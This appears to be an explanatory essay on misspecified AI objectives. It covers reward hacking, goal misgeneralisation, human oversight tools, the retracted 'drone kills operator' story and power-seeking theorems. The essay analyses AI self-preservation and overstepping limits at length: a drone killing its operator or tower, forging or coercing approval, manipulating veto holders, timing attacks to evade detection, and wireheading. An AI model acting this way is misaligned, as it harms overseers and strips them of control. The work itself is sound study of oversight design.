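# Misspecified objectives in deployed AI systems and what human oversight can do about them

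## What is a misspecified objective, and what tools do overseers have?

An objective is whatever people build, train or tell an AI system to achieve, often expressed as a number to maximise. It is misspecified if pursuing it well produces results that the people who set it did not want. Because the fault lies in the objective, a more skilful system may make the results worse.

The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use and sets its task, score and limits. The overseer is the person who watches the system and can intervene. An intervention usually has little effect on the system's score, but sometimes the overseer keeps the system from earning more points. A much-repeated story about a military drone and its operator describes this conflict.

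### Rewards, penalties and totals

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a reward of one point for every item of rubbish it drops into its bin. Suppose the office floor holds 20 items, the robot picks up one a minute, and its shift lasts an hour. If it cleans the floor and then waits, it finishes with 20 points. If it tips the rubbish back onto the floor twice, taking a minute each time, and picks it up again, it finishes with 58 points. That score is nearly three times as high, but two items are left on the floor, which is worse for anyone who wanted a clean office.

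Russell and Norvig gave an early example in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). A clever agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning. They wrote that the cleanliness of the floor is a better measure, but is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

The obvious repair is to deduct points when the robot tips its bin. A penalty of 10 points per tipping is too small, since tipping it twice still leaves 38 of the 58 points. With a penalty of 25, cleaning once and waiting scores highest of these plans, but the penalty does not deter a robot from fetching a full bin from the office next door. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an objective that mentions only one part of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving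 a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and many other things a robot could damage, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

Training aims at the total over time, which researchers call the return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it in the usual way as

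G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later points count for less. With γ at 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. With γ close to 1 it counts almost in full, and then it can pay to give up points now (the minute spent tipping the bin) for more of them later.

Reinforcement learning turns such a score into behaviour. The system starts with a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. It tries actions, a program computes the rewards, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody tells the system which actions to take. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* treats this as good practice, because a goal should specify what people want to achieve and leave open how to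 achieve it. This openness makes the method useful, but it also lets the robot learn to tip over its bin. If the robot knocks the bin over by accident during training and then earns 20 points for picking up the contents, the algorithm makes the actions that led to those points more likely, including knocking over the bin. The robot doesn't have to want points or understand that anyone would object for this to happen.

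### Three sources of trouble

This kind of bad behaviour can come from a training reward that measures the wrong thing, a deployer's instruction that leaves something out, or a system that learned a different goal from the one its trainers scored.

Carelessness is usually not the only reason a training reward is flawed. Amodei and colleagues explain that people would like to base the reward on something like how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That is impractical for every training example, so designers use simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can then earn the reward by disabling its own vision. Human judges help, but they also have incomplete information. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a system trained with human feedback to grab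 a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it.

Incomplete instructions matter most for language-model agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through a task with some independence. Such an agent gets its objective in two stages. Developers first give it general tendencies by training it on a large body of data and then, as Ngo and colleagues describe, fine-tuning it by reinforcement learning with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent later receives its specific task as verbal instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company wants its models to combine instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A "chain of command" gives each instruction an authority level, which settles conflicts. Under the same framework, OpenAI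 wants an agent with an underspecified task to fill in the details itself while avoiding irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises.

A deployer who writes "cut our storage bill by a third" without adding "and keep the backups" is relying on the agent to have learned the second part in training. The omission does no harm if it has, but otherwise the agent may meet the target by deleting the backups.

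Both of these faults count as misspecification, because somebody gave the system the wrong objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term this way, for a goal, given by a developer or user, that is an imperfect proxy for what that person intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a gap of this kind is a possible defect in the criterion and does not imply that the system will exploit it. Many robots would never discover that they could tip the bin.

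An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world where it gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. When the researchers ran the agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training contained the information needed to learn that apples were rewarded and shields were not, since the agent did eat some apples and gain points for them. But "prefer shields when there are monsters" and "prefer shields" produce nearly the same behavior in a short episode, so an agent with the wrong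 goal would still score well in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have the problem.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from incompetence. The shield-collecting agent, for example, was good at collecting shields. Shah and colleagues define the "goal" only by behaviour, as a task the system can be seen to perform well, without claiming that the system represents it internally or desires it.

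A wrongly learned goal can produce the same behaviour as a misspecified one. Suppose the cleaning robot picks a signed contract up off the floor and shreds it. The deployer may have told it to clear away all paper. Or its trainers may have correctly rewarded it for removing only rubbish, but the rubbish and the paper in training were always the same items, so it learned to remove paper.

Applying the original reward to the bad behaviour can distinguish a misspecified reward from a wrongly learned goal. The behaviour scores well if the reward was misspecified and badly if the agent learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues give an example of a wrongly learned goal. They took an agent from an earlier project, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide, and swapped in a guide that took the wrong order. The agent kept following, and its score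 kept falling, although it could observe the negative rewards. This check is often unavailable after deployment, when there may be no reward being computed and people see only the conduct. The two faults can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent can be given an imperfect goal and then generalise it in an undesirable way.

A better reward or a fuller instruction fixes misspecification, while a wrongly learned goal calls for more varied training. "Misalignment" is a broader, somewhat loose term that covers both problems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects definitions and finds that some authors define misalignment by a system's goals and others by its behaviour.

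### What an overseer can do

Someone who wants to save the next contract does not have to settle which fault is to blame, because the tools are the same. Monitoring means observing a system's actions, outputs or internal activity to notice trouble. An override is a human decision that blocks or replaces a single action while the system keeps running. Shutdown stops the whole system.

Overrides come with an important default, which determines whether the system may act when no human responds. An approval rule lets the system act only after a human says yes, while a veto rule lets it act unless a human says no. The two can give identical results when the overseer is alert and the connection is good, but if no answer arrives, only the veto rule lets the system act.

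| Tool | What the overseer does | If the overseer is silent or the message is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Watches actions, outputs or internal activity | Trouble goes unnoticed |
| Override under an approval rule | Says yes before the system acts | The action does not happen |
| Override under a veto rule | Says no to an action | The action goes ahead |
| Shutdown | Stops the whole system | The system keeps running |

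An approval rule is the cautious choice for the cleaning robot, but it takes up human time on every action, and doing nothing is not always harmless. Shutdown can also cause harm unless it ends in a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave the system without its causing harm. Parking a car leaves it in a safe state, but cutting its power in the fast lane does not. Amodei and colleagues note that if a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly ceasing to act may be "anything but passive".

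The European Union's AI Act puts most of these tools into law. Under its human oversight rule, as consolidated in July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must let overseers monitor them, override or reverse their output, and halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These duties are not yet in force. The *Article 14* page on the site AI Act Documents gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

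All these tools depend on four things. The overseer needs enough information to see that something is wrong and which response would help, and enough time to respond before the harm is done. The overseer also needs authority, so that a refusal is binding and not just recorded, and a working channel, so that a command reaches the system and changes what it does.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw a similar list from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. On their account, oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a stop button that doesn't work (no channel) or decisions that the workplace ignores by default (no authority).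 Lack of time can undermine more than one of their conditions, since a few seconds' warning may be too little to understand the problem, and an override available for only a split second may be impossible to use.

Overseers also need self-control and fitting intentions, which equipment cannot supply. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of driverless cars as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, whatever controls that person has. People also tend toward automation bias, which means trusting a system more than it deserves, especially when it has worked well for a long time. For some uses, a human check is not possible at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too fast for people to check.

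The four needs are connected. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied participants who oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about what people felt, not how well they did the job, but they suggest that taking away an overseer's authority may also weaken their grasp of the situation.

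Even with all four in place, oversight can fail if the system works against it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, override it or shut it down.

### What a guarantee is

Here, a guarantee is a claim that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. For example, "the stop button halts the robot within a second" becomes a guarantee when we add the assumptions that the wire is intact, the switch cuts power to the motors, and nothing, including the robot, has blocked the button.

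Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises the reward while lowering the true value. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the reward is 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen. Assuming the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this reward is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no change that increases its reward leaves fewer rooms clean. If only the attic is rewarded, the reward becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values it less.

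Under the reward for attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 and delivers one clean room. If the robot can act partly by chance, it could instead clean just the attic, and only half the time, which scores 0.5 on average and delivers half a clean room. Switching to the second policy raises the score but leaves the house dirtier on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a robot may use any policy that involves chance, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives the same reward whatever happens. They describe their definition as conservative, since a pair counts as hackable if such a switch exists, even if training would never find it.

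According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, proofs that real AI models meet certain safety conditions assume that the testing context matches the deployment context, and the methods do not yet scale to large models.

A guarantee also covers only the specification as written. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore separates validation, which belongs with defining a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. An engineer could correctly verify that the cleaning robot maximises the number of items it drops into its bin, even if that is the wrong objective.

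## Why would a drone attack its own operator to score points?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulation that never took place, in which a drone killed its operator because the operator was keeping it from scoring points. Hamilton corrected himself on 2 June but called the outcome "plausible", and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The story is still worth examining because its argument doesn't depend on anyone having run the test.

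### What Hamilton described

The conference was the Royal Aeronautical Society's Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* reproduces the Society's original summary of the talk. In that summary, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites. The operator sometimes told it not to attack a site it had found, but, in Hamilton's words, "it got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead.

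The story spread quickly, and the Society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton said he had misspoken. He said the drone was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, gave the same denial to the fact-checkers at Full Fact. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events happened, and no details of where the thought experiment came from. Tuquero (2023) rated the viral version false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*.

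The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. But Hamilton himself has withdrawn the story, which leaves little reason to doubt the office's denial. The episode is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, and the argument has to be judged without it.

### Ten targets at ten points each

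Suppose the drone meets 10 targets on a mission and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. It works under a veto rule, so it may fire unless the operator says no, and a "no" stops the strike. The operator vetoes 30% of the strikes on average.

If the drone obeys its operator, it can expect to destroy 7 targets and score 70 points. If it kills the operator before the first target, nobody can forbid a strike and it scores 100, a gain of 30. Destroying the tower gains it the same 30 points, because the extra points come from stopping the operator's refusals, not from the operator's death. The incentive shrinks during the mission because each remaining target adds 3 points to the expected gain. After five targets, the drone can expect to gain only 15 points from an attack.

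These figures depend heavily on what the drone is allowed to do when it hears nothing from the operator. In the Society's summary, a human gave the final go or no-go, which sounds more like an approval rule. If the weapon stays locked until the operator says yes, a drone that has killed its operator can't fire and scores 0, which is 70 points worse than complying. The War Zone raised this problem at the time, asking how a strike that needed human input could have gone ahead and whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters.

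An approval rule still rewards the drone for obtaining approval, however it does so. If it can forge the operator's signal or threaten the operator into approving every strike, it scores 100 again. So the rule protects the operator's life only while the drone needs a living operator to produce the signal.

Hamilton's version of the story also makes sense only if a "no" from the operator stops the drone from firing but getting no reply doesn't. If the drone could fire after a "no" and still collect its points, it could ignore the operator, and attacking would waste a missile.

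The deployer can also change the score so that the drone earns 10 points for a strike the operator vetoes, the same as for one it completes. Complying then earns 70 points for completed strikes and 30 for vetoed ones. The total of 100 is the same as the drone would get by removing the operator, so the attack gains nothing. The two rewards have to match quite closely. With 8 points for a vetoed strike, complying earns 94 and the attack still gains 6. With 12 points, complying earns 106, and the drone would score even more by provoking vetoes, up to 120 if the operator refuses every strike.

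| Set-up | Score if the drone complies | Score if it attacks or cheats | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto rule | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Approval rule, operator removed | 70 | 0 | −70 |
| Approval rule, yes forged or coerced | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Veto rule, vetoed strikes also score 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

So far the attack always succeeds and costs nothing. Let *p* be the chance that it works, let *c* be the points the drone loses through the time and missiles it uses, and suppose that a failed attack gets the drone grounded with a score of 0. If the operator vetoes a share *q* of the strikes, attacking pays under the veto rule when

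100*p* − *c* > 100(1 − *q*)

With *c* at zero and 30% of strikes vetoed, the attack raises the drone's expected score only if its chance of working is above 70%. That threshold rises to 95% if the operator vetoes 5% of strikes and falls to 20% if the operator vetoes 80%. The drone therefore gains most by removing the operator who intervenes most. This is a problem for oversight design because a deployer who expects a bad objective will want an operator who intervenes a lot.

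A drone has an incentive to attack its operator only if four conditions hold. The operator's interventions must lower the drone's score. The drone must be able to carry out the attack. It must have learned, or be able to infer, that attacking leads to more points. And it must remain free to act after losing contact with the operator.

If the drone earns the same points for vetoed strikes, a veto no longer lowers its score, and a securely enforced approval rule prevents it from striking when it hears nothing from the operator. Whether it can attack the operator at all depends on engineering. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block the possibility entirely, for instance with a geofence, a boundary in software that the weapon won't fire across. A geofence around the operator still leaves the communication tower exposed unless someone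 protects that too. Penalties have a similar problem. In the second step of Hamilton's scenario, the drone loses points for killing the operator, so it destroys the tower instead.

### When the human hands out the points

Hamilton's operator only blocks strikes. In some systems a person also gives the reward, which changes the kind of attack that would raise the system's score. Amodei and colleagues warned about this in 2016, seven years before Hamilton's talk. In a real system, something physical has to compute the reward, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, although textbooks treat it as simply coming from the environment. An agent that can act on enough of its surroundings could tamper with that equipment and give itself a high reward regardless of what it had done. Researchers call this wireheading. If a human helps determine the reward, the agent has an incentive to "coerce or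 harm them in order to get reward".

Killing the person who awards the points would usually be a poor strategy, for the same reason it fails under an approval rule, but intimidating or deceiving that person could earn the drone a high score. Amodei and colleagues thought this form of reward hacking looked particularly hard to avoid, though they added that such problems might not arise in the relatively simple systems of the time.

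### Would a trained drone ever find the attack?

A drone that learns purely by trial and error cannot learn an attack it has never tried. It could learn to attack its operator in a simulator only if the simulation included an operator on the map, a missile that could hit the operator, and code that stopped the vetoes after a hit. People who build a simulator for hunting missile sites have little reason to include any of that. The veto would more naturally come from a few lines of code with no location on the map, so nothing in the simulation could damage it.

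Even with the operator on the map, the drone has to discover the attack by chance. Suppose the attack takes five particular moves in a row, and an untrained drone picks each move at random from ten. It will complete the sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. The first four moves earn no points by themselves, so training doesn't reinforce partial attempts. A training run can include millions of missions, so the drone might still find the attack, but this would depend on luck and the simulator's design.

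In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled…*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that events could have happened as Hamilton described. In the same article, Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI and once worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous systems, said that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things. He said this is usually because an agent has taken its directions literally or found a hack in its reward, and rarely because it has reached some higher-level understanding and turned on its controller. His favourite example is a bot that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. The bot was able to press pause, and doing so once would have been enough for training to start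 reinforcing it. Shooting the operator takes many more steps, most of which would be missing from the simulator.

This is a good objection to the story as Hamilton told it, because he described a system that people trained in simulation by giving and taking points, but it is weaker against a system that plans. Amodei and colleagues describe agents that use a model of the world to consider which future states a sequence of actions may lead to. Such an agent can compare two imagined missions, one worth 70 points and one worth 100, without ever having attacked anyone. Its model must include the operator, the link between the operator and the vetoes, and what happens when that link breaks. A narrow flight planner may contain none of this. A language-model agent has probably been trained on a lot of text about operators, radio masts and chains of command, and could infer the rest.

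A planner that works out that an attack would score well will choose it only if it ranks plans by that score and little else. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that language models are much less prone to pursuing a goal this literally than systems with a hard-coded goal. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living human, because this is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o that goal and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could therefore supply the part of the objective that the instruction left out. But this is weak evidence of how it would act, because the question strongly hinted at the right answer and nothing in the conversation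 rewarded the model for giving a different one.

### Does almost any goal favour staying in operation?

The drone's incentive comes from a specific combination of score and rule. A much broader argument is that nearly any goal gives a capable system some reason to avoid being stopped, whatever its designers intended.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-driven systems will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explains briefly that a robot that has been turned off plays no chess, so a robot with this goal should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

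Like Hamilton's drone, the chess robot can end up attacking the person who tries to stop it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist protects more games than resisting once. Nothing in the robot's objective counts against murder. As in the drone example, the robot needs some means of stopping a person, and it needs to understand what the plug does. A chess program with no body and no information about power supplies would lack both.

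Four years after Omohundro, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea the name philosophers now use, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom argues that a few such goals would help with a very wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't rely on a system to develop good goals just because it becomes more intelligent.

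A system's tendency to protect its goals may matter as much to an overseer as its tendency to protect its survival. If its operator plans to retrain it to hunt fewer missile sites, the system can expect that fewer sites will be destroyed afterwards. The retraining therefore looks like a loss by the system's current goal, even though the system keeps running. Philosophers dispute this step. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

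Thorstad objects to the "therefore" in Bostrom's thesis, which moves from the claim that something would help with a goal to the claim that agents will pursue it. Agents have many goals at once, so the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with plenty of things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Going from pursuing some power to pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently is an even bigger step. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for catastrophe need to show that agents will pursue that much power, and that they fail to do so.

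His point about many goals applies well to the drone, which has only one source of points in the example. That is why 30 points are enough to justify killing someone.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" is vague, and several researchers have tried to define it mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states (possibly with an element of chance), and a reward for each state. They then ask which policy is best as the rewards vary while the states and actions stay the same.

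Their running example is small enough to work through by hand. From a starting point, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down, and it cannot go back. The left room has one place where the agent can stay, the right room has two, and shutdown is a state it never leaves, which makes four places to stay in total. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will generally look for the one with the highest reward.

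Take four different rewards and deal them out to these four places in every possible order. There are 24 orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. (The agent can also alternate between two places in the left room, which can only add to the cases where it stays on.)

To show that "most" reward functions favour staying on, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and count how many of these versions favour each choice. Their theorem guarantees that at least half favour avoiding shutdown in this example. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three-quarters and extended the approach to many kinds of agent that don't act optimally. The share can grow in worlds with more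 possible outcomes. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately, since staying alive leaves so many other places to end up.

"Power" has a technical meaning in these papers. It is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the best return the agent can get starting from state s, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't control it. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right room from which the agent can choose between two resting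 places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

So an agent can seek power in this sense by walking into a room with two chairs. Turner and colleagues also conjecture in their discussion that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when such policies disempower other agents.

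The proofs also rely on the strong assumptions that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The shutdown result further assumes that the agent's only objective is its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The example also treats shutdown as an outcome the agent can choose to avoid, and it doesn't include an overseer who could switch the agent off.

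A more basic worry is that engineers choose the rewards in training rather than drawing them at random, and the agent learns something from them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to address this by considering only the goals that fit everything the agent did in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

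The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 5 once for shutting down, or a reward of 2 each time it visits another state. If those visits are together worth two full visits after discounting, staying on is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. With the rewards swapped, shutting down is worth 2 and staying on is worth 10, so the agent stays on. Neither state came up in training, so both goals fit the training record equally well.

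Each place the agent can revisit often enough allows such a swap. With *n* of these places, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine places the share is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to the future. Finally, they assume that the new situation cannot lead back to any state from training. This last assumption suggests a remedy, which is to include situations in which people shut the agent down in its training. The theorem relies on swapping rewards among states that training never reached, so it no longer applies if training covers those situations. More varied training also prevented the mistake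 made by Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad accepts the theorems as mathematics but disputes what they imply about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of reassigning those values among the states would lead it to do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. That majority matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other assignments, and the theorems include no model of training that would settle this.

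Thorstad gives the example of a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values that a decent person places on the two outcomes would turn that person into a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, the great majority of ways to reshuffle the values favour a crime. Yet nobody concludes that decent people are decent by luck, and Thorstad expects that an AI system with a reasonable, imperfect capacity to learn values from reasonable, imperfect data would not need luck to behave decently either.

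Thorstad's other counterexample, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely among them, counting sheep, but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter it. Either designers can easily fix the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but if it is right, counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

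This criticism seriously weakens the case for using the theorems as forecasts. Krakovna and Kramar partly address it by excluding goals that don't fit the training record, but they still assume that the goal is picked at random from those that remain, which is open to the same objection. The criticism doesn't affect the drone arithmetic, which works out what behaviour earns the most points under one known scoring rule and doesn't involve counting goals.

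In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by giving an agent random desires and working out which choices become more likely. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards self-preservation, the one that matters most for off switches, and concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to such an agent making the choices that promote its own survival.

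In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against both critics. An agent that survives can always do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Survival therefore preserves the outcomes available without the agent and usually adds others. Suppose a missile site has a 90% chance of still standing tomorrow if the drone is gone. A surviving drone can leave the chance at 90% or cut it to 10%. Surviving is better for a drone whose goal favours destroying the site and no worse for one whose goal favours keeping it. Across random goals, survival is the better option more often than not, and some agents will even take a risk to survive.

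Tarsney's result applies only when one option includes everything the other offers, and real choices nearly always involve a trade-off, with each option closing off something the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that in many such cases we can't use any ranking by power to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. The drone's choice is one of these cases, because attacking the operator opens up the vetoed targets but may close off every later mission. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since little would remain closed to them.

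For anything weaker, the outcome depends on what the agent would gain and lose from each option. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) builds its argument on this and doesn't count goals either. If a goal takes time to achieve, the possibility that a human will override it lowers the expected result, so a lower chance of override is worth something to the agent. Whether the agent acts on this depends on what it can do and what it would lose by doing it, and Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The agent might remove the overseer, but it might also comply, make itself indispensable, or influence the overseer so that a veto never comes. If no way of reducing the chance of a veto would gain the agent more than it loses, Clark calls the loss from vetoes a regret and not an incentive. The drone is in that position under a forgery-proof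 approval rule, because it still loses 30 points to vetoes but would lose 70 by killing the operator.

Influence worries Clark most because even a system with a good objective could use it. A system that correctly aims at human welfare has no reason to kill the people it serves. But if it serves a million people and three of them hold the veto, any harm it does by manipulating those three barely reduces total welfare.

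All of this assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and learns nothing from being overruled. The drone fits this assumption because its score gives a site 10 points whatever the operator knows about it. If the drone were unsure what a site was worth, the operator's "no" could be evidence that the site is next to a school and worth far less. Clark accepts a result from research on the off-switch game, a simple model of a machine that a human can turn off. The result is that an uncertain agent does better by deferring to the human under certain conditions, including that the human is reasonably rational. An uncertain drone that killed its operator would then lose the information it needs to choose its targets.

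## Does a penalty for harming the overseer solve the problem?

A penalty deters an attack if it is larger than the number of points the drone would gain by attacking. In the ten-target example, killing the operator raises the drone's expected score from 70 to 100, so any penalty above 30 points should be enough. If the deployer sets it at 50, attacking earns 100 − 50 = 50 points and complying earns 70, so a drone that maximises its score leaves the operator alone.

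Fairly small changes to the example make this penalty fail.

| Change to the example | Score if the drone complies | Score if it attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ten targets, 50 points off for killing the operator) | 70 | 50 |
| The drone destroys the communication tower instead | 70 | 100 |
| The mission has 20 targets | 140 | 150 |
| The drone pays the penalty only half the time | 70 | 75 |

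With 20 targets, the drone loses 60 points to vetoes, but the penalty for the attack is still 50, so attacking earns more than complying. The same is true of any mission with 17 or more targets. It is also true of a ten-target mission if the operator vetoes 60% of strikes, because complying then earns 40 points and attacking earns 50.

The last row matters because the penalty applies only if a person or program notices that the operator is dead and works out that the drone did it. If that happens half the time, the expected penalty is only 25 points. The drone's expected score also rises by 5 points for every ten percentage points it takes off the chance of a penalty, for instance by attacking when enemy fire could explain the death.

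With *n* targets worth 10 points each, an operator who vetoes a share *q* of strikes, and a chance *d* that the drone pays a penalty *P*, attacking pays when

10*nq* > *dP*

The left side is what the vetoes cost the drone, and no penalty changes it.

### Longer lists and larger penalties

A deployer can also penalize the drone for attacking the tower. The drone could then switch off its own receiver, fly behind a mountain where the signal doesn't reach, or shoot down a relay aircraft. Each of these still raises its score from 70 points to 100, because a penalty discourages only one way of getting the extra points.

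A list of penalties is enough if it covers every route that the drone can find and carry out. That may be feasible for a drone that controls only its flight path and one type of missile. It is much harder for a system that can write software and send messages. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) does not assume that designers can specify all the relevant constraints, and looks for a more general method.

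The deployer could instead replace the list with one broad penalty, applied whenever the drone loses contact with the operator, whatever the cause. But bad weather can also break the link. Suppose the program that applies a penalty of *P* catches half of all attacks and wrongly penalises 10% of compliant missions. Complying then earns 70 − 0.1*P* and attacking earns 100 − 0.5*P*. The penalty has to be above 75 to deter the attack and below 700 to make compliant missions worth flying, since a drone that stays in its hangar scores 0. If false alarms rise to 40% of compliant missions, the penalty has to be above 300 to deter the attack and below 175 to make flying worthwhile, so no penalty can do both.

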